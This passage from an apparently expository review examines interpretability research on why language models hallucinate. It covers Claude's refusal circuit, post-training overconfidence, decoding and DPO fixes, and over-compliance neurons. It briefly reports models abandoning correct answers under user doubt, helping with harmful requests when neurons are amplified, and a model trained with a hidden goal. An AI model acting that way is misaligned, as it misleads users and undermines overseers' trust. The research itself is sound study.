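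One weakness in the evidence, which the researchers don't discuss, is that low activity in the "known answer" features doesn't always lead to an answer. On the unedited Batkin question, which Claude declined, these features were at 28% of their level on the Jordan question. The explanation therefore depends on some further difference between Karpathy and Batkin, such as a weaker "unknown name" signal for Karpathy, and on a threshold that the researchers didn't measure.

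Claude may also have known a correct answer. In one published transcript, it goes on to explain that the ImageNet paper was mainly written by other people, then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. If Claude could reliably produce that title under other conditions, it made its first error despite knowing a correct answer, and the refusal at −10× suppressed a true answer along with the false one. Anthropic's summary describes misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, which fits Karpathy poorly because Claude's guess drew on his field.

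### How far one hallucination can be generalised

Lindsey and colleagues claim only that some hallucinations come from misfires. They describe their cases as existence proofs and acknowledge that the selection is biased toward what their tools can detect. The Karpathy case is decent evidence for that modest claim, because the hallucination occurred naturally and disappeared after an edit based on the hypothesis.

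One example doesn't show how common misfires are. A researcher looking for an example could find the same one whether misfires caused 1% of Claude's false answers or 80%. Estimating the share would require hundreds of hallucinated answers, along with correct answers and abstentions about equally familiar people. The "known answer" features are supposed to be active on correct answers too, so finding them active on most hallucinations wouldn't show much by itself. It would be more useful to test whether they distinguish a familiar person whose papers Claude can name from an equally familiar one whose papers it can't. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what Claude knows, or just a guess based on the entity.

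The mechanism also covers only a narrow situation, in which a short question names one entity and Claude either starts to apologize or doesn't. In a long biography of Michael Jordan, the pathway was presumably suppressed before the first claim. It is an open question whether anything like it becomes active again before a doubtful claim partway through the text. The study doesn't cover cases where a model misstates a document the user supplied.

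When Cheang and colleagues tried ordinary abstention training, it worked poorly on wrong answers driven by an association with the subject. The link between "Karpathy" and a famous deep-learning paper looks like such an association, so if Karpathy-style errors are common, this training may miss many of them. However, the study covered different models and did not look for "can't answer" features.

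### What "default" means here

In this study, "default" refers to a starting condition inside the computation. Other features usually override it before the first word of the answer, so Claude answers most questions.

The "can't answer" default also seems to depend on the dialogue format. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any dialogue between a human and the Assistant, Claude continued with "Pickleball". They regard guessing as the natural behaviour after pretraining, since text containing that phrase nearly always goes on to name a sport. They attribute the caution to fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which Claude learned to act as the Assistant. This explanation is probably right, but they compared two prompts on the finished model, not Claude before and after fine-tuning. The prompts also differ in more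 than format, because the unfinished sentence almost has to continue with a sport, while an apology is a natural reply to a question.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of a Gemma model more directly, using a single feature dictionary for both. The features specific to the chat version include one that is active when the model lacks access to information and two that are active when the user has stated something false. Together they are similar to Claude's "can't answer" features. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that post-training connects an existing familiarity signal to abstention, but it also suggests that some of the features for declining are new.

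It is less clear that the "can't answer" features are on in every dialogue. Lindsey and colleagues infer this from connections in a few graphs, and they don't report how many dialogues the features are active in. The same paper does report such a count for a different feature, in a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. That feature was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the dialogue format.

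If fine-tuning creates the default, a model with different fine-tuning may not have one. The Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models that never abstained when Brzezinka tested them may be examples. Such a model can hallucinate without a misfire because it has no working refusal to suppress. It keeps guessing, as Claude did with pickleball. The misfire hypothesis therefore applies only to models that have learned to abstain, and suppressing "known answer" features in the others would probably achieve little.

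Some models may have a stronger default than Claude's. *FineTuneBench* (2024) fine-tuned commercial models on facts about fictional people. Google's Gemini models still mostly replied that they knew of no such person, and the researchers suspected that the original instruction training was too strong for the new training to overcome. That would fit a default refusal, but the study did not examine Gemini's internals. The models also failed to memorise coding updates, so the fine-tuning may simply have been ineffective.

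### Attempts on open models

Outside researchers can't edit Claude's features, so independent tests have to use open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe public software that draws attribution graphs for small models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Users of one website had already generated more than 7,000 graphs. The review reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original paper's findings, such as the intermediate step through "Texas" when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The review's examples do not include the default refusal circuit, possibly in part because small models tend to have less interesting behaviour to explain.

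An informal experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B used the Batkin example. The experimenter found 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, the features raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, so it replaced "golf" as the most likely next word. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6% and the output stopped making sense.

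This result is much weaker than it sounds, because a base model has no habit of refusing and the experiment therefore could not test whether familiarity suppresses a refusal. The 4,697 features also presumably include some that represent basketball, so the edit may only show that adding basketball to a prompt makes "basketball" more likely. In Claude, by contrast, the "known answer" edit produced chess even though the researchers had not added anything about chess. When the experimenter removed all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt, the probability of "basketball" fell from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much.

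A real replication would have to use an open chat model that abstains without steering, and find both the features that turn refusal on and the ones that turn it off. Che and Li found that natural values of the unknown-entity feature barely affect abstention in Gemma. This doesn't refute the account of Claude, whose "unknown name" features may work differently, but it is a reason not to assume that other models have the same circuit.

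### Whether the circuit has led to a fix

Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary reports a change to Claude based on this circuit or compares hallucination rates before and after such a change. Anthropic attributes Claude's refusals to anti-hallucination training Claude had already received, and presents the circuit as an explanation of how that training works.

The edits suggest a crude remedy, which is to weaken the "known answer" features so that Claude needs stronger evidence before it answers. Doing so at −10× stopped the false claim about Karpathy, but at −20× it also stopped the correct answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues don't report whether an intermediate setting would prevent most false answers and keep most true ones, and they did not test either edit on an ordinary mix of questions. Without those results, we can't tell whether the remedy is much better than abstaining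 at random. A more precise repair would make the "known answer" features depend on the requested fact as well as the name, which would probably require training with many questions on obscure facts about famous people.

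## Confidence that appears in the last layers

The refusal pathway in Claude affects whether the model answers at all, but it doesn't explain why a model that answers wrongly often gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. One proposal is that the middle layers still represent uncertainty about the answer and the last few layers remove it. If so, researchers might be able to catch confident errors by reading earlier layers, or prevent them by limiting the effect of the last ones. There is good evidence that post-training makes models overconfident, but the evidence that the last layers are responsible is much weaker. Remedies that target the last layers or read earlier ones have done little to reduce the number of false answers.

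### Overthinking and DoLa

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models simple classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with solved examples in the prompt. When the examples had wrong labels, the models tended to copy the mistake. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that accuracy in the early layers was similar with right and wrong labels. The two diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with wrong labels declined, an effect the researchers call overthinking. GPT-J, one of the models, averaged 37% accuracy with wrong labels, but 48% when the researchers switched off every layer after the sixteenth.

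Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect of wrong examples in a prompt to attention heads in late layers that copy labels from earlier examples. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples, averaged over 14 datasets, and barely affected accuracy with right ones. This is a convincing explanation of how false statements in a prompt mislead a model. But a model answering a trivia question from memory has no wrong label to copy, and Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than confidence.

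Chuang, Xie and colleagues turned the contrast between layers into a way of choosing tokens in *DoLa* (2023). Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use a simplified version of its scoring rule:

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{last}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{mid}}$$

Here $z_{\text{last}}$ holds the last layer's scores for all tokens, $z_{\text{mid}}$ holds the scores that the logit lens gives for an earlier layer, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $z_{\text{mid}}$ to subtract. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Saskatchewan. The last layer gives a score of 10 to Saskatoon, the province's largest city, and 9 to Regina, the right answer. If an earlier layer gives them 8 and 2, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ the new scores are 8.4 and 8.6, and the model answers Regina.

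DoLa therefore favours tokens whose scores rise between the earlier layer and the last. This helps if the right answer emerges late, but in overthinking the late layers push the right answer down, and subtracting the earlier scores pushes it down further. Huang and colleagues describe such a case with the real Saskatchewan question. In Qwen3-8B, Regina ranked second at layer 16 and fourteenth just before the last layer, and the model answered Saskatoon with 98.7% confidence.

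### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA, a collection by trivia enthusiasts. The models always chose the most probable next token. The researchers measured confidence in an answer of $T$ tokens as the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities:

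$$\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

They count a wrong answer as a confident error if $\bar p$ is at least 0.95. For instance, the post-trained Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99.2% confidence.

The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two give the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from their counts.

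| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Confident answers wrong, base | Confident answers wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% | 23% |

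Only 3% or 4% of the base models' confident answers were wrong. The post-trained models gave far more confident answers that were false. Overall calibration was also worse after post-training, with Mistral-Nemo's ECE rising from 0.017 to 0.264. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 98.6% were false.

The exact multiples are less trustworthy, because the base counts are so small that a few dozen errors either way change the ratio a lot, and the paper's tables are inconsistent. A later table gives Qwen3-8B 92 confident errors before post-training and 924 after, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. In the main table, post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but a breakdown by question set shows it rising on both PopQA and TriviaQA. It is therefore unclear whether post-training produced more false answers overall, but the number of confident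 errors rose by a factor of about ten or more in every version of the count.

Chat formatting might explain some of this. Post-trained models normally receive a question inside markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and base models don't. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave post-trained models the question with only "Q:" and "A:" around it.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, bare question | Post-trained, chat format | Share of the increase left without chat format |
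|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. But the last column, again calculated from their counts, shows that removing the chat format eliminated between half and 85% of the increase, which suggests otherwise. The control is also imperfect, because the bare prompt left out both the chat format and the instruction and two solved examples that the base models saw.

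Still, confident errors remained at least four times as common as in the base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the broader claim with a different measure. It reports that, when asked explicitly for their confidence, post-trained models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without the chat format.

Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B with published intermediate versions, to see when the confident errors appeared. The base model made 63. The count rose to 258 after training on example conversations, 621 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers also became more common at each stage, but more slowly, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4%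 to 13%.

Overconfidence also weakens detectors that rely on variation among a model's answers. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones. When the researchers resampled the confident errors ten times at moderate randomness, 68.4% kept producing the same false entity. They don't specify whether the two AUROCs cover all answers or only confident ones. If they cover only confident ones, that selection would explain part of the drop, because an answer with a probability above 0.95 will usually come up again.

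*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) offers a partial check without a confidence filter. On 790 questions about common misconceptions, all ten answers from a post-trained model fell into a single group 40% of the time. On those questions, every sampling-based detector has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it gives them all the same score. A measure based on token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.60. The loss of variety therefore looks real, but the samples still differed on the other 60% of questions. A different method of grouping the answers raised the 40% to 79%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

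### Whether the late surge marks an error

To find out where the confidence comes from, Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the first token of each answer. They measured the gap between the two highest scores at layer $l$, called the logit margin:

$$M_l = z^{(l)}_{(1)} - z^{(l)}_{(2)}$$

In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin between the leading token and the runner-up on confident errors stayed below about 0.3 until layer 26 and then passed 4 within three layers. A margin of 0.3 makes the leading token about 1.3 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable. The token that ended up most probable took the lead for good only at about layer 28. These results are the main evidence for the idea that confidence appears in the last layers.

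Confident right answers show the same surge, as they must, because the researchers selected both groups for high final confidence. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.95, the runner-up has at most 0.05, so the final margin is at least $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$. The base model's rare confident errors surge in the same way. Post-training changes how often wrong answers reach high confidence, but the layer-by-layer curves can't show why, because the researchers left out the uncertain answers.

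The surge detects confident errors less well than the model's final confidence does. The rise in the margin from the middle to the late layers separated confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.62 in Mistral-7B and 0.59 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.66 and 0.72 for final confidence. The layer at which the winner took the lead scored 0.61 and 0.50.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reaches a similar result with five other models. Wrong answers tended to settle later than right ones in 97% of the comparisons, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3, so settling late is a weak sign of an error.

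The logit lens may also exaggerate how undecided the earlier layers are. The tuned lens applies a learned correction to each layer before decoding it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two on about 205,000 tokens in a 12-layer model. At the seventh layer, the top choice was the correct next token 10.8% of the time with the logit lens and 19.0% with the tuned lens. Both reached 39.0% at the last layer. Some of the apparent indecision therefore comes from the logit lens. But accuracy still rose fastest in the later layers with the tuned lens, so the late build-up is at least partly real. Huang and colleagues used only the logit lens, and nobody has repeated their margin measurements with the tuned lens.

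Two of their own results fit poorly with the idea that the last layers erase uncertainty. First, entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, was already far lower at layer 16 in the post-trained model than in the base model, so post-training had changed the middle layers too. Second, after ten passes of preference training, a linear probe could separate Mistral-7B's confident errors from its confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.80 at layer 31. The information the probe uses is therefore still present near the output, even though the final probabilities hardly reflect it.

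Some of these errors seem to happen even though the model knows the answer, and others because it doesn't. On the TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B got confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 in the model's final scores, so the right answer was often close to being chosen. On PopQA the median rank was 42. Huang and colleagues say that the model suppresses the true answer, but it may never have learned the answer if the fact is obscure. Mistral-7B seems to have known the answer in the Saskatchewan case, whereas the wrong founding year it gave for the University of San Diego looks more like ignorance.

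Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) go further in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* and describe a "commitment layer" after which a hallucination is inevitable. Several of their examples involve words with two meanings, as when Olmo 2, asked about a bass at a concert, says it is a fish. Their main quantitative evidence is a correlation of −0.86 between hallucination rates and a score for how strongly a model's final-layer associations favour the right reading. A strong correlation is not surprising, because those associations directly shape the answer, and it doesn't establish that an error is irreversible after a particular layer.

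### DoLa and a cap on preference training

Huang and colleagues tried several ways of removing confident errors without retraining. DoLa did best among those that kept at least 97% of confident right answers. In Llama-3-8B it cut confident errors from 324 to 297, or 8.3%, and kept 97.1% of the right answers.

Even this small gain may be partly noise. A comparison across four models included ordinary decoding with no intervention as a control, and 3.7% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B and 3.2% in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared anyway. DoLa eliminated 6.2% and 3.4%, respectively. In Qwen3-8B, DoLa eliminated 5.7%, but the model also lost about a fifth of its confident right answers.

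Telling Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" when unsure had a much bigger effect, removing 74.8% of its confident errors but also 34.8% of its confident right answers. Treated as flags, those abstentions have an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for abstaining at random. (The paper's summary table pairs the loss of right answers with a reduction of only 5.6% in confident errors, apparently from a different model.) The same prompt removed only 5% to 18% of confident errors on the other three models, so it isn't a dependable fix either. But the comparison shows how much the 97% requirement limits what any method can achieve.

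The main remedy in *The Alignment Paradox* changes preference training. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each training item has a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

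$\Delta$ is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did at the start. Training minimises $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant, usually 0.1 in these experiments. Increasing $\Delta$ always lowers this loss, even when the starting model had no information about which answer was true. Huang and colleagues argue that increasing $\Delta$, which compares whole answers, also increases the logit margin, which compares two tokens.

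Their version puts a ceiling on the gap:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln |V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's first token and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ passes the ceiling, widening the gap no longer lowers the loss, and the item stops changing the model. The ceiling is meant to be lower where the starting model is uncertain, but in practice it changes little. Mistral-7B's average entropy on the test questions was about 0.9, which gives a ceiling of about 3.5 with its vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO led to 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling to 142, and the default adaptive ceiling to 138.

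The ceiling also has little effect early in training. The push from each item is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and it falls to about 4% of its initial strength by the time $\beta\Delta$ reaches 3.8. The ceiling should therefore matter mainly when training repeats the same items many times. This held when the researchers trained the already post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs. The model began with 1,615 confident errors and an accuracy of 47.8%.

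| Passes through the data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Difference | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | −2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | −14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | −35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | −30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The main result is that after eight passes, capped DPO produced 850 fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, a 35.3% reduction. By then, ordinary DPO had added 794 confident errors to the starting model's total, and capped DPO had removed 56, so about 93% of the difference is added errors that the cap prevented. Ordinary DPO had also lowered accuracy by four points, and a developer monitoring accuracy would probably have stopped much earlier. Eight passes of capped DPO gave only about 4% fewer confident errors than one pass of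 ordinary DPO.

The capped model also improved slightly on the starting model, making 8% fewer confident errors after ten passes. But ECE rose from 0.279 after the first capped pass to 0.363 after the tenth, so confidence became less reliable overall. The hallucination rate didn't improve. The starting model got 52.2% of all questions wrong and the capped model 52.4%. The cap is probably a sensible safeguard for long preference training, but it doesn't make a model more truthful than it was before.

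Supplying the facts worked better. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a passage or database entry containing the right answer, it corrected a net 57% of its confident errors. This is a best case for retrieval, since a real search engine may not return a passage with the right answer.

### Lowering the confidence a model states

Most users can't see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make the stated number too high. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. Gradient methods need a quantity that varies smoothly, so the researchers subtracted the average score of six low numbers, from 0 to 30, from the average score of six high ones, from 70 to 99. Changes in this difference correlated with changes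 in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt in which the model appeared to have given the right answer, and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence. For each connection between two components, they multiplied how much the first component's output changed between the two prompts by how sensitive the confidence score was to the second component's input. They averaged that sensitivity over several steps between the two prompts, because a single measurement can miss a component that is already fully active.

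The strongest 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced about 70% or more of the difference in confidence between the two prompts, and larger sets reproduced more than 85%. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the confidence score. These tests are stronger evidence than the logit-lens curves because they measure the effect of changing the model. In Qwen, most of the important components were in the last third of the layers. In Llama, the most important component was an attention head in layer 14 of 28, so "the last layers" doesn't describe this circuit very well.

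A control experiment replaced Qwen's answers with other answers. In one case, Qwen had wrongly said that the politician Henry Feilden was an architect. Across the questions in the test, substituting the right answer lowered the confidence score by 8.5 on average. A plausible wrong answer such as "priest" lowered it by 7.7, and an irrelevant one such as "board game" by 8.7. The circuit therefore raises confidence in whatever the model has said, whether or not it is true. Cases where the right answer raised confidence depended on entirely different components, so this circuit is only part of how a model arrives at its stated confidence.

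Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the average overconfidence direction from the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. On PopQA, the best steering strength reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. The model has already written its answer before the steering begins, so the steering changes the stated confidence but doesn't correct false answers.

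The new confidence could still help a user decide which answers to check, but only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. ECE doesn't measure this, since a model that states the same confidence for every answer can have an ECE of zero. Zhao and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but they report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

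Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, that separation almost certainly shrank. A model that assigns 20% confidence to every answer and is right 20% of the time has a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's scores without steering suggest that its accuracy is roughly 20%, so its best ECE may mostly reflect confidence falling to about that level on every question. The result for Qwen is more encouraging, since its ECE and Brier score were both best at the same strength.

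Simple recalibration also did better than steering. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve that converts a stated confidence into a probability, using answers that people have marked right or wrong. On Llama and PopQA, it reached an ECE of 0.008, against 0.020 for the best steering. It also had a lower ECE in the other three comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, including 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on a set of Google search questions. They don't claim to beat such methods and present the steering mainly as further evidence for the circuit. Both methods need marked answers, Platt scaling to fit its curve and steering to choose the best strength. As long as the fitted curve slopes upward, Platt scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it preserves how well the original confidences separated right answers from wrong ones.

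## Wrong answers despite stored knowledge, and neurons tied to over-compliance

The familiarity features and Claude's refusal pathway both concern cases where a model fails to detect that it doesn't know the answer. They don't explain why a model sometimes gets a question wrong when it can answer the same question correctly. Simhi and colleagues show that this happens under ordinary conditions, though it seems to account for only about a tenth of wrong answers to trivia questions. Other researchers attribute hallucination to a general tendency to give users what they ask for, which they trace to a tiny set of neurons. Those neurons help predict wrong answers, but nobody has shown that suppressing them makes a model more truthful.

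### Testing whether a model knows an answer

Simhi and colleagues gave each model three solved examples and then a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They collected the model's most probable answer and five more sampled with moderate randomness, and compared each with the reference answer. They labelled the answer known if all six matched and unknown if none did. For each of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they labelled about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers as known. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions for which some but not all of the six answers matched.

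They then asked the known questions again with one solved example and a new introduction. Some introductions told the model to be accurate, some imitated a chatty user, one described a weak student called Bob who only had to pass a test, and another group were mostly ordinary requests for help. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

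With the mostly ordinary requests, the models got 4% to 5% of the known questions wrong in TriviaQA and 7% to 11% in Natural Questions. The wording may not be the only cause, because the new prompts also had two fewer solved examples.

These percentages leave out the questions the models didn't know the answer to, which account for far more of the wrong answers. If a model gets all of those wrong, errors on questions it knew the answer to make up about 8% to 10% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA and 4% to 5% on Natural Questions.

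Simhi and colleagues also sort hallucinations by certainty, which gives four kinds:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer known | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Answer unknown | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

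The high-certainty errors are also more consistent across prompts. On Natural Questions, the high-probability errors that Mistral-7B made under different prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for equally large random sets of its errors.

### What counts as knowing

The label "known" depends on how the researchers ask. Simhi and colleagues tried eight versions of their test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, varying the examples, the randomness, and the number and length of the answers. On average, two versions agreed on 92% to 94% of the labels, but the version without solved examples agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. Format probably explains part of this disagreement. Without examples to show that a short answer is expected, a base model may produce a rambling one, which the test counts as ignorance.

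Six wrong answers don't prove that the fact is missing, either. Simhi and colleagues cite *Inside-Out*, in which Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report that a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues look for this hidden knowledge with probes on the model's internal activations. The six-answer test would label such a fact unknown, so the true share of errors made despite knowledge could be well above a tenth. The test can also label a fact known when the model has only guessed the same right answer six times.

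Commercial models also fail to use facts they have. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions that asked for the right scientist. In the version that depended most on recall, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these cases, the model could answer the relevant factual questions separately but still chose the wrong scientist.

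Hu and colleagues argue that the model follows whichever association was more common in its training data. Their mathematical argument assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two scientists, which nearly guarantees that result. But the low error rates of the best models suggest that the deciding fact usually makes a difference. The task also requires comparing several facts, so a model may fail through poor reasoning as well as poor recall.

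### Recovering the fact by steering

Steering can't supply a missing fact, so if the labels are right, it should correct errors made despite knowledge much more often than errors made from ignorance. To test this, Simhi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones and added five times the difference to 48 attention heads. They calculated the difference separately for each kind of error.

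The table gives their results for the mostly ordinary requests. The last column shows the share of right answers that became wrong when the direction for errors despite knowledge was applied.

| Model and questions | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Errors from ignorance corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 21.2% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 15.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
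| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 18.5% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 13.4% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 19.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 23.2% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The gap between the first two columns is decent evidence that the labels reflect a real difference. But every answer in the first column had flipped from right to wrong after a small change to the prompt, so almost any disturbance might flip some of them back. A push of the same size in a random direction would show how much the chosen direction matters.

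Steering spoils only a small share of right answers, but these usually outnumber the errors it corrects, because a model gets most of the questions it knows right. Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Llama knows, it gets about 52 wrong and 948 right, so steering would correct about 8 answers and spoil about 29. Steering would spoil more answers than it corrected in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and type of introduction. Simhi and colleagues used steering to check their labels and don't recommend it as a remedy. A remedy would have to be more accurate than this to correct more answers than it spoils. In a pilot test, steering a different part of Llama, the layers' neurons, corrected 32% of the errors despite knowledge but spoiled about 15% of the right answers.

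### Selecting the H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons associated with hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that stated the answer, not filler such as "The answer is".

For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they calculated how much the neuron contributed to its layer's output:

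$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the combined output of the neurons in the layer, and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron $j$. A very active neuron can still score low if its output weights are small. The researchers averaged these scores separately over the answer tokens and over the remaining tokens.

Gao and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else. The training penalised the total size of the weights, which pushed nearly all of them to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. The probes used between 0.001% and 0.035% of neurons, far below the 0.1% in the paper's headline claim. In Gemma-3-4B, the probe used about 35 of 348,160 neurons.

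The next table shows how accurately the classifiers detected hallucinations, with the accuracy of classifiers using the same number of random neurons in brackets. On the first three sets, right and wrong answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Nonexistent things |
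|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78% (62%) | 72% (56%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81% (61%) | 71% (57%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (60%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% (65%) | 69% (59%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% (56%) | 63% (53%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% (68%) | 67% (59%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

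The H-Neurons outperform random neurons in almost every test, and they usually still work on questions unlike those in the training set. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about nonexistent things. But random neurons are a weak baseline, and a comparison with an ordinary probe that reads the whole hidden state would be more informative.

### Turning compliance up and down

Gao and colleagues propose that H-Neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

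- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- following a supplied text that contains false information
- abandoning a right answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- helping with harmful requests

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four, though not always smoothly. For example, as the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to the user's doubts more often at first and then less often. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, as the paper's plots suggest, switching the neurons off lowers compliance by only about three points on average.

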